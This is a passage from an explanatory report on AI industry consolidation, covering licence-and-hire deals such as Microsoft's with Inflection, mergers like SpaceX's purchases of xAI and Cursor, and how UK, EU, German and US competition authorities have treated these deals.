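The fullest public record of a licence-and-hire deal is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. It describes five arrangements that Microsoft made in March 2024 with Inflection AI, an American startup with a chatbot called Pi.

Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees individually, and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection kept its models and could license them to others. It paid a further sum in return for Inflection and its shareholders waiving any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the conditions. Finally, it agreed to lend back some of the engineers it had hired, so they could help Inflection's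 new staff.

Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use their knowledge without the risk of a lawsuit. The licence fee also gave Inflection money to repay its investors. The software may have mattered least, since the CMA noted that models quickly become outdated without the team that develops them. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* called the fee excessive because it considered Inflection's models uncompetitive.

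### Why buyers prefer it

In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities of a large acquisition and may have to wait up to 30 days before completing it. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) examines six licence-and-hire deals from 2024 and 2025 and argues that they would have required notification if the buyers had bought the startups outright. The companies acted as though the rule did not apply. Three people who had worked on such agreements told Griffith and Metz (*New AI deal*) that the large companies wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* (Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes) reports that Microsoft did not want people to see its plan as an acquisition.

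A regulator can still treat such a deal as a merger, as the CMA did with Microsoft and Inflection before clearing it. But the CMA opened its formal inquiry in July 2024, four months after Microsoft announced the hiring (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

The deals can also be quick. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent on 1 March 2024 and announced their deal on 19 March. In 2025 OpenAI spent months negotiating to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant, for about $3 billion. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and paid $2.4 billion for a licence, according to Inc.'s *Google Poaches Windsurf’s Founder as Top AI Talent Chooses a Big Paycheck*.

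A company that licenses technology and hires people instead of buying the business can avoid most of the debts, contracts and lawsuits that usually come with a takeover, along with products it does not want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had an assistant, Copilot. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the published decision omits. Avoiding review was therefore probably not the only reason for structuring the deal this way.

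### Inflection and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member. Investors put in more than $1.5 billion and valued the company at $4 billion when it was barely a year old. Inflection trained its own models, and the last one before the deal, Inflection-2.5, did about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests. The company also worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on a computing cluster that it called one of the largest in the world.

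Its free chatbot, Pi, was less successful. In February 2024 it ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits, with less than 5 percent of the total. Its visits grew little over the next two months, while those of many competitors grew strongly. The data exclude mobile apps, so they may understate Pi's use.

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, and renegotiated a $140 million line of credit, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Nearly all of Inflection's 70 or so employees joined Microsoft, including Suleyman and Simonyan. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, though the CMA redacted the details.

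The reported payouts to investors are hard to reconcile with the price. Maginative reports that investors in Inflection's first major round received 1.5 times their money and that those in a later $1.3 billion round received 1.1 times. Repaying the whole later round at that rate would take

1.1 × $1.3 billion = $1.43 billion

which is more than twice Microsoft's entire payment. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* mentions payments only to Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors". Microsoft and Nvidia had themselves invested in Inflection, so the largest backers may have taken little cash. Inflection may also have had unspent money to add to the fee.

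Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, a former head of research and development at Mozilla, shifted the company to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 the company limited free users' messages to Pi to reduce the strain on its chips. Two years later it had about 60 employees and had raised no new money, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). Hoffman was still on its board.

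Pi is also still running. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced a return to consumer products with Pi Journeys, a chatbot for people who are becoming parents, changing careers or caring for relatives. The company attributes the product to new work on memory and on fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model instead of training a new one.

At Microsoft, Suleyman became head of a new consumer AI division. Its first large models appeared in August 2025 and fell short of the competition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026) says Microsoft's renegotiated OpenAI contract freed the company to pursue more ambitious models.

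In March 2026 Microsoft took Copilot away from Suleyman so that he could concentrate on building models. The Copilot app had just over 6 million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Gemini, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. By August Ali Farhadi was leading the company's Superintelligence team. He told Foley (2026) in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency in AI was a long-term mission.

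According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Microsoft's Copilot sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. Hiring Inflection's team gave Microsoft experienced model builders within weeks, but two and a half years later it still buys much of what it needs from other developers.

### The other deals compared

The table gives the terms of the Inflection deal and eight others. Most of the figures for 2024 and 2025 are Fridman's.

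| Startup and buyer | Price | Who moved | What the deal left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff | A company with new leaders, about 60 staff in 2026 |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | At least $330 million | Nearly two thirds, with the founders | About a third of the staff |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | 30 of 130, with the founders | An employee-owned chatbot company that no longer trains its own models |
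| Covariant and Amazon, August 2024 | $380 million | About a quarter, with the founders | A robotics company that a whistleblower called a "zombie" |
| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | About $14 billion, for 49 percent of the shares | Chief executive and some senior engineers | A data supplier that lost Google and OpenAI as customers |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The product and most staff, which the coding company Cognition bought days later |
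| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | Not disclosed | Chief executive and others | A separate chip company |
| Contextual AI and Google DeepMind, May 2026 | $80–90 million | More than 20 researchers, with the chief executive | A separate company under new leadership |
| Huxe and Apple, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Some staff received job offers | An audio app that had already closed |

Several prices are estimates from unnamed people. Griffith and Metz reported $3 billion for the Character.AI deal when it became public, but later accounts put it at $2.7 billion. Amazon never published what it paid in the Adept deal. Griffith and Metz's figure of at least $330 million is about 80 percent of the $414 million that Adept had raised. Fridman cites a report that Adept's backers recovered their investment without a profit, so either the fee was higher than $330 million or Adept still had cash.

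The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. Meta paid $14 billion for 49 percent of the company, just short of a majority, at a valuation of about $29 billion.

The two deals from 2026 are much smaller. CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports that the startup had raised $80 million in 2024, about as much as Google's parent company paid. Apple's agreement with Huxe became public only through a European Union database of notices from large technology companies, according to Appleosophy's *Apple Strikes Acqui-Hire Deal With Huxe, Founded by Ex-NotebookLM Developers*. Similar small deals elsewhere may never become public.

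### Who gains and who loses

In a takeover, every shareholder receives part of the price. A licence-and-hire deal lets the buyer decide how much to pay the company and how much to pay the people it wants to hire.

Suppose a buyer would pay $1 billion for a startup. Investors own half of it, the people the buyer wants own 30 percent, and the other employees own 20 percent. In a takeover they would receive $500 million, $300 million and $200 million. The buyer could instead pay a $500 million licence fee, which the startup passes on to its investors, and offer the people it hires $400 million in pay. The buyer saves $100 million, the people it hires gain $100 million, and the investors receive the same as before. The other employees miss out on the $200 million they would have received in a takeover and keep shares in a company without its founders. The deal can go ahead because it needs the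 agreement of the founders and main investors, but not of the staff who stay.

Outcomes for employees and investors vary. Fridman writes that employees left behind often lose the value of their shares. But *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) reports that Character.AI gave its remaining employees one-time payments and shares in the restructured company. Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion from Meta's deal.

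These deals can also hurt the customers of the company involved. After Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest client, stopped buying data from it because they feared that Meta would learn about their work, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both companies had to find other suppliers, and Scale lost business for reasons unrelated to the quality of its data.

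Engineers who expect such deals may hesitate to join a startup. They often accept lower pay in return for shares, and those shares are worth less if the founders can leave for a large company and so reduce the startup's value. Fridman argues that this would make it harder for new AI developers to recruit, though her evidence consists of individual cases and investors' comments.

### Effect on the number of frontier developers

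Of the nine startups, only Inflection, Character.AI and Adept built their own large language models. Scale AI and Groq supplied other developers with data and chips, Covariant worked on robots, and the remaining three mainly made applications. None of them had led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

Inflection was the closest of the three to the frontier, since its models were comparable with many of the best on standard tests. Character.AI had more users than Inflection's Pi, but they mainly talked to invented characters, which does not require the most capable model. The deals therefore removed perhaps one developer near the frontier and two that might have reached it.

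Licence-and-hire deals may also have added a competitor. Microsoft was not a leading model developer in 2024 and now has a team trying to become one. Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for its superintelligence effort, and by May 2026 its best model was close to the leaders on Epoch's index. It is unclear how much of that progress came from the Scale deal, but hiring a startup's leaders can help a large company keep competing. In that case, the field has as many competitors as before, but more of them belong to companies that already own data centres and sales channels.

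It matters whether the three model developers would have survived without the deals. Fridman argues that the buyers chose successful companies, not failing ones. Griffith and Metz give a different account, in which it became clear that some prominent AI startups would not succeed and large companies took advantage. Comparing each price with the money the startup had raised gives a rough test:

- Inflection: $650 million against more than $1.5 billion, or about 43 percent
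- Adept: at least $330 million against $414 million, or about 80 percent
- Character.AI: $2.7 billion against about $200 million, or more than 13 times

The ratios for Inflection and Adept leave out what the buyers paid the staff they hired, so they understate what the teams were worth. But investors rarely accept a fee smaller than what they invested if they expect the company to prosper on its own. Inflection had raised enough to train one generation of competitive models, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to pay for more. Microsoft had an interest in making Inflection look weak, but Pi's small audience supports the claim. A company in that position would sell partly because its past training runs were worth little without another, larger one.

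Character.AI was in a stronger position. Haekens reports that it no longer trains its own models because it lacks the capital, but the deal partly caused that shortage. According to Griffith and Metz, about $2.5 billion of Google's payment was to buy out shareholders, including up to $1 billion for co-founder Noam Shazeer. That money could have paid for a lot of training if an investor had put it into the company instead.

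A company may also hire a team partly to keep it from a competitor. Suppose a startup's team would create $300 million of value if it stayed where it was. Two large companies would each gain $200 million from hiring it, and each would lose $150 million if the other did. A company that expects its rival to hire the team will pay up to $350 million to get there first:

gain from hiring + loss avoided = 200 + 150 = $350 million

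A licence-and-hire deal can move a team out of a startup where it would have been more productive. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper on this kind of "talent hoarding", attributes the harm to the poor use of talent rather than the loss of a competitor. On this account, a deal could do harm even if the startup had no chance of reaching the frontier.

Google's deal with Windsurf fits the pattern because it kept Windsurf's leaders from joining OpenAI. But Google also had an ordinary reason to hire them, since it was developing its own coding agents. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show why Google made the deal.

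Fridman cites economists who reach a related result about wages. When a few large companies absorb independent employers, researchers have fewer places to work, so the remaining employers can pay less. Reported pay for AI researchers was very high in 2025, which suggests that competition for the best of them was still strong, but it is weaker evidence about the engineers whom the buyers left behind.

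There is still little systematic evidence on these deals. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and case examples. The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* identifies trends from a law firm's list of AI transactions. To measure the effects, researchers would need to compare these startups with similar ones that received no such offer and follow the staff on both sides for several years. There have been few large deals, and the first is less than three years old.

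A startup's founders can also refuse a takeover. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to Inc., Sutskever apparently blocked the sale, and Meta planned to hire the laboratory's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. The laboratory lost Gross but kept Sutskever, around whom its investors had built their plans.

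## Full mergers and acquisitions

When a startup's founders agree to sell, as Sutskever apparently did not, the buyer gets the whole company, including the right to decide what it works on. An acquisition reduces the number of independent AI developers only if the acquired company was an independent AI developer, and most large AI acquisitions so far have involved other kinds of business.

### Google, DeepMind and Google Brain

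In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google's own laboratory, Google Brain, recalls that DeepMind had only 55 or 60 employees. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million for its deal with Inflection, which had about 70 employees.

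DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to win back some independence. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Slashdot (2021), one of the founders' ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. OpenAI later got better terms from Microsoft because other cloud providers wanted its business, but DeepMind's founders could not turn to another backer, since Google already owned the company.

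In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis said that one team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress. Bloomberg's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Both laboratories had been working on large general-purpose models. Jeff Dean says he wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split people and computing capacity between them, and that Google should build a single model, which became Gemini.

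The likely gain from pooling computing capacity is modest but valuable. If doubling a model's performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, a team that doubles its compute improves its model by about 11 percent. In Sutton's model of competition on quality, that improvement raises a developer's share of sales from 25 to about 31 percent if it starts as one of four equal developers.

The merger also put fewer people in charge. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit and wanted simpler decisions and greater speed (Hassabis, 2023, *Announcing Google DeepMind*). A year later Google moved all its remaining model-building teams into the unit, giving its product divisions a single place to go for models, according to Pichai's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports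 to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), so the laboratory, whose founders once sought a nonprofit structure, no longer has its own chief executive.

Google's position has fluctuated since the merger. In May 2026 its best model ranked second on Epoch AI's index. By August its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and Dean had left with three colleagues to found a startup. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had rehired through the Character.AI deal, also left. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", partly because it allocated its computing capacity badly, a problem the merger was meant to solve.

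In November Google's new Gemini 4 models put it back among the leaders. An Arabic version of a Financial Times article in the Emirati daily Al Bayan reports that Gemini researchers had pinned the SemiAnalysis verdict to their desks and now demanded a retraction. Kavukcuoglu said the recovery came from investments the company had chosen six or seven months earlier. No one can tell how Google would have done with two laboratories, because its chips and money would have helped either way.

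The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind did not change the number of competitors, since Google had owned both laboratories since it bought DeepMind in 2014. But two teams may try different methods even when they share an owner. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of finding an important method in a given year, at least one would find it 51 percent of the time. A merged team would have to be much better than either to match that. Outsiders lost little from the merger if, as Dean suggests, the two laboratories were mostly repeating each other's work.

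### X, xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, Google and others. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. xAI's model, Grok, already ran inside X, so the merger put the model and one of its main distribution channels under the same owner.

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in exchange for shares. SlashGear's *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Neither X nor SpaceX had been a frontier developer, so neither merger reduced the number of frontier developers. The SpaceX merger may have kept that number from falling, because xAI reportedly used up $13 billion of cash in 2025 and, as part of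 SpaceX, no longer had to persuade investors to cover such losses on its own.

SpaceX also raised money by listing its shares in June. Within days, it was worth $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At that value, it could buy a $60 billion startup by issuing new shares worth about 2 percent of the company.

Musk's data centres also earn rent from Anthropic of $15 billion a year, more than xAI's reported cash use in 2025. SpaceX has to cover power, staff and chips, and its spending on AI may have risen since 2025. Still, Anthropic's payments now help fund Grok, a competitor to its own models, and the rented capacity helps Anthropic serve its customers.

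This makes SpaceX's AI business hard to drive out of the market. If Grok sells badly, SpaceX can rent more chips to other developers and keep training models. It could also stop developing models if it decided that renting out chips was more profitable, which would leave the field with one fewer developer without any merger.

### Vertical integration and foreclosure

A company integrates vertically when it owns more than one stage of making and selling a product. In AI, the stages include chips, data centres, models and applications. Integration can lower prices because separate companies each add a profit margin, while a single owner needs only one.

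A vertical merger can also lead to foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of one stage of the supply chain to shut out competitors at another. It might refuse to supply them, charge them more or give them worse service. It might also stop buying from them or steer its own customers away from them.

Foreclosure has a cost, because the company loses the business it turns away. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $4 a month on each customer who uses its model through another company's application, and $10 on each customer of its own application. If it cuts off the other application, a fraction D of those customers will move to its own. The cutoff pays if

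10 × D > 4, so D > 0.4

More than 40 percent of the customers have to follow. If the other application also offers good models from competitors, most customers may choose one of those.

### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, and until its purchase it let developers choose among models from several companies. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed a $10 billion partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the company for $60 billion, according to the investor Tunguz's blog. SpaceX announced the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August, paying in shares. SpaceX wanted a coding tool to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Cursor wanted chips, and said SpaceX's computing capacity would help it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, according to Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*.

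SpaceX now owns the data centres, the models and the application, so it could give Grok the best place in Cursor, or make other developers' models slower or more expensive there. The company says customers will keep their choice of models. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, now a senior vice president at SpaceX's AI unit, said it was "continuing to double down" on model choice, and that its command-line tool offers models from Anthropic and Google.

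The first threat of a cutoff came from OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor. On 28 August it announced that it would stop supplying them on 12 November and would not offer Cursor new ones. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

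OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, which would have reduced the effect.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December it reversed its decision to cut off Cursor. Cursor, which had just been renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The new agreement has stronger protections covering SpaceX's use of the models and their outputs. Neither company has published its details or price.

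OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX wants OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Both are plausible but unconfirmed. The reversal also fits the example above if customers can easily switch models, since OpenAI would have lost sales to Anthropic and Google in a tool that was making about $4 billion a year in revenue by August.

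### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December 2026, and the US Department of Justice is asking how it would affect competition. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who have shared at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

Officials have asked whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", two people told Reuters (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). Nvidia could gain an advantage without blocking anyone, by making sure new models run well on its own chips first and giving AMD or Google less engineering help. A company choosing a model would then find Nvidia's chips the easiest to use.

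Nvidia would risk little by doing this. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million a year. One large chip order could be worth more than that, so Nvidia could still gain overall if the platform lost many of its customers. Nvidia's ability to shut competitors out is less certain, because a developer can publish the same model files on another website, although the users, discussions and software around them would be harder to move.

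Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' models, clouds and computing platforms and that users will not need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia made a similar promise about SchedMD, a supercomputer software maker it bought in December 2025. The Hugging Face promise covers access, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether Nvidia gave every chip equal engineering support.

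### Why the leading developers have not merged

In early December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX were still separately owned. OpenAI and Anthropic have considered a merger, but it did not happen. Ilya Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, later testified that the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board rejected the offer. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late.

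Price is now a much bigger obstacle than it was in 2023. When Anthropic listed, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. Alphabet, which already owned 13.4 percent of it, was worth about $3.49 trillion. To buy the rest with its own shares at the listing price, Alphabet would have to issue about $1.3 trillion in new shares, and Anthropic's other shareholders would end up with about 27 percent of Alphabet. Buyers normally have to offer more than the market price, and a 30 percent premium would add about $390 billion.

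The buyer would also take on the target's contracts. A merged Anthropic and OpenAI would have more than $1.6 trillion in spending commitments, some of them for capacity it might not need if it trained one line of models instead of two.

Even a buyer with enough money would need the consent of the founders and the trust at Anthropic, Zuckerberg at Meta, or the nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors at OpenAI. A hostile takeover, in which a buyer goes directly to the shareholders against the board's wishes, would therefore probably fail at any of the three. Competition authorities would also review any merger.

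High valuations protect developers from acquisition only while investors believe in them. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's sales fell far short of its spending commitments, the company's value could drop quickly, and the people who control it might prefer a sale to bankruptcy. The most likely buyers would be the companies that already supply its chips and own part of it, which for Anthropic include Google, a direct competitor. xAI was also losing money, but Musk could sell it to SpaceX, another company he ran, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an owner who could do the same.

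## How competition law treats these deals

Competition authorities would certainly review a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most deals that tie AI developers to larger companies are harder to classify, because the larger company took a minority stake, a licence or a team, and the developer remained a separate company. In merger control, the legal review of deals that may reduce competition, authorities must therefore first establish jurisdiction by deciding whether the deal counts as a merger. This usually depends on whether one company has gained control of the other, or at least influence over it. If an authority finds neither, it normally cannot go on to assess whether the deal harms competition, however much money changed hands.

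### Four tests for a merger

Britain has the lowest threshold for review. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which falls well short of control. A company with more than 25 percent of the votes usually has such influence because it can block important resolutions, and the CMA may look at holdings of 15 percent or more. Contracts and financial dependence can also create material influence. The next levels are practical control without a majority and then outright control, and moving up a level counts as a new merger.

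The deal must also be large enough. In 2024 the CMA could review a deal only if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million. The CMA can now also review a deal if one company has UK turnover above £350 million and supplies at least a third of some product in the UK, provided the other has a link to the UK. This third test suits deals in which a very large company buys a stake in a young one.

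In the European Union, a deal counts as a merger only if it brings a lasting change of control, defined as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company's strategy. An investor that can advise but cannot impose or veto strategic decisions does not have control. The main size test requires at least two of the companies to each have EU turnover above €250 million, which few startups have.

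Germany's Federal Cartel Office can review a deal worth more than €400 million even when the target has almost no revenue, as long as the target has substantial operations in Germany. German law also covers some deals that give the buyer influence over the target but not control.

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits buying any part of a company's shares or assets, even without gaining control, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* gives $133.9 million as the value above which the agencies review most deals in advance. But the advance filing rules, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, apply to voting shares and assets. Amazon's shares in Anthropic do not fit easily into these categories because they are non-voting. A non-exclusive licence generally does not count as an asset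 purchase, because the startup can still license the same technology to others. This helps to explain why buyers in licence-and-hire deals ask for non-exclusive licences even when nobody else is likely to want one.

### The decisions so far

European authorities have made at least nine decisions or public statements on whether partnerships and hiring deals between large technology companies and AI developers fall under merger control.

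| Date | Authority | Deal | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Germany | Microsoft and OpenAI | No review | OpenAI had no substantial German operations when Microsoft invested |
| May 2024 | UK | Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger | No material influence |
| June 2024 | EU | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger | No lasting change of control |
| September 2024 | UK | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
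| September 2024 | EU | Microsoft and Inflection | No decision | No jurisdiction |
| September 2024 | UK | Amazon and Anthropic | No review | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
| November 2024 | UK | Google and Anthropic | Not a merger | No material influence |
| November 2024 | Germany | Microsoft and Inflection | No review | Inflection had no substantial German operations |
| March 2025 | UK | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a new merger | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

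The authorities blocked none of the deals and imposed no conditions. Only one of the nine outcomes, the British clearance of the Inflection deal, was based on a finding about competition.

The Mistral case was easy because Microsoft had put only €15 million into the French developer, convertible into less than 1 percent of its shares. Google's case was closer because it had invested billions in Anthropic, but its shares carried no votes and Anthropic remained free to buy computing capacity and sell its models elsewhere. The CMA judged the contracts as they stood in 2024. Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, and a long commitment of that size could matter to a test that considers financial dependence. Google's ownership is capped at 14.99 percent, just below the level at which the CMA may start to examine a shareholding.

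The Amazon case would not end the same way now. Anthropic's British sales were too low for a review, so the CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had influence over the company. At the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, it would pass the new £100 million threshold if Britain accounted for about 0.2 percent of its sales. The CMA could probably review any new step, such as a contract, that gave Amazon materially more influence over Anthropic.

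Of these deals, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) the longest to review. The CMA invited comments in December 2023, just after Microsoft had helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI, and reached its decision 15 months later. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but that this had not increased to control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing capacity. The CMA stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

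This shows a weakness in merger tests that require a change in one company's influence over another. Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory and authorities had little reason to act. That influence became far more valuable as OpenAI grew, but a target's growth does not count as a merger. The CMA could have acted only if Microsoft had gone from influence to control, and the contracts of 2025 and 2026 took it further from control.

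### Hiring a team as a merger

All three European authorities that looked at the Inflection deal thought a company could make an acquisition by hiring another company's staff. The CMA treated the team, its know-how and the technology licence together as part of a business. The European Commission thought Microsoft had gained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position, and Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the deal a merger in principle.

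The European cases then failed for lack of jurisdiction. Inflection's sales were below the Commission's thresholds, so seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a dispute over the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review the deal themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests. Germany could not review the deal under its price test either, because Inflection did too little business there, although the price was high enough.

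European authorities have other ways to review deals. Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) cites the earlier *Towercast* ruling, which lets an authority examine a small acquisition after the fact if the buyer already dominates its market. Several EU countries can also call in deals below their usual thresholds. These powers are less predictable than a filing rule, and *Towercast* applies only to dominant buyers. Microsoft was not dominant in chatbots in 2024. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) nevertheless advises companies to ask whether a hiring deal amounts to a merger even when no assets change hands, and warns that an authority might challenge a deal after it has closed.

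### American action since 2025

In the United States the main dispute is over what counts as an asset. David Wong argues in the *Yale Law Journal*, according to a summary in the National Law Review, that human capital can be one, so hiring a startup's leaders and core engineers could be an illegal acquisition even if the startup survives. One objection is that a company does not own its employees, who can leave. Google paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, and Noam Shazeer had left again by August 2026. But employees can also leave after an ordinary takeover of a startup, which a court would treat as an acquisition even if every engineer resigned the next day.

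The agencies have shown interest but have not brought a case. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from part of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff's report on cloud partnerships, now chairs the commission. According to Mayer Brown, he confirmed in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure hiring deals to avoid filing, and said such deals can neutralise young competitors. Mondaq reports that another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried about firms hiring people mainly to keep them from working for rivals.

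A medical technology case shows how the FTC might proceed. In 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought a heart-valve developer for $115 million up front, just below the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and agreed to pay more later. The FTC alleged that Edwards had arranged the price to avoid a filing. Mondaq's *Substance Over Form* reports that Edwards and the seller settled for $12 million in July 2026, without Edwards admitting wrongdoing. The FTC relied on a long-standing rule that lets it ignore any device a company uses to avoid filing and judge the deal by its substance.

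To apply that rule to Inflection, the FTC would first have to show that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid filing. The report that Microsoft did not want the deal to be seen as an acquisition would help. The FTC would then have to show that the deal was in substance a purchase of assets, which raises Wong's argument again. That difficulty did not arise in the Edwards case because Edwards had plainly bought a company.

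A new filing rule would be a more direct solution. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* reports that in March 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on which deals companies should have to report, including licence-and-hire deals. The FTC has told a court that it expects to propose a new rule by the end of the year. Its last change to the filing system, proposed in June 2023, took effect in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later for exceeding the FTC's authority. If the next rule took as long to go from proposal to taking effect, companies would not have to comply until the second half of 2028.

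Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* describes enforcement in the first half of 2026 as more permissive, with the agencies clearing or declining to challenge a series of large technology and AI deals. Waiting to challenge a deal later is risky, since judges have recently been reluctant to break companies up. In September, a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of online advertising declined to make it sell its advertising exchange and imposed rules on its conduct instead, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*. A licence-and-hire deal would be even harder to reverse, because a court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

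### The EU's new merger guidelines

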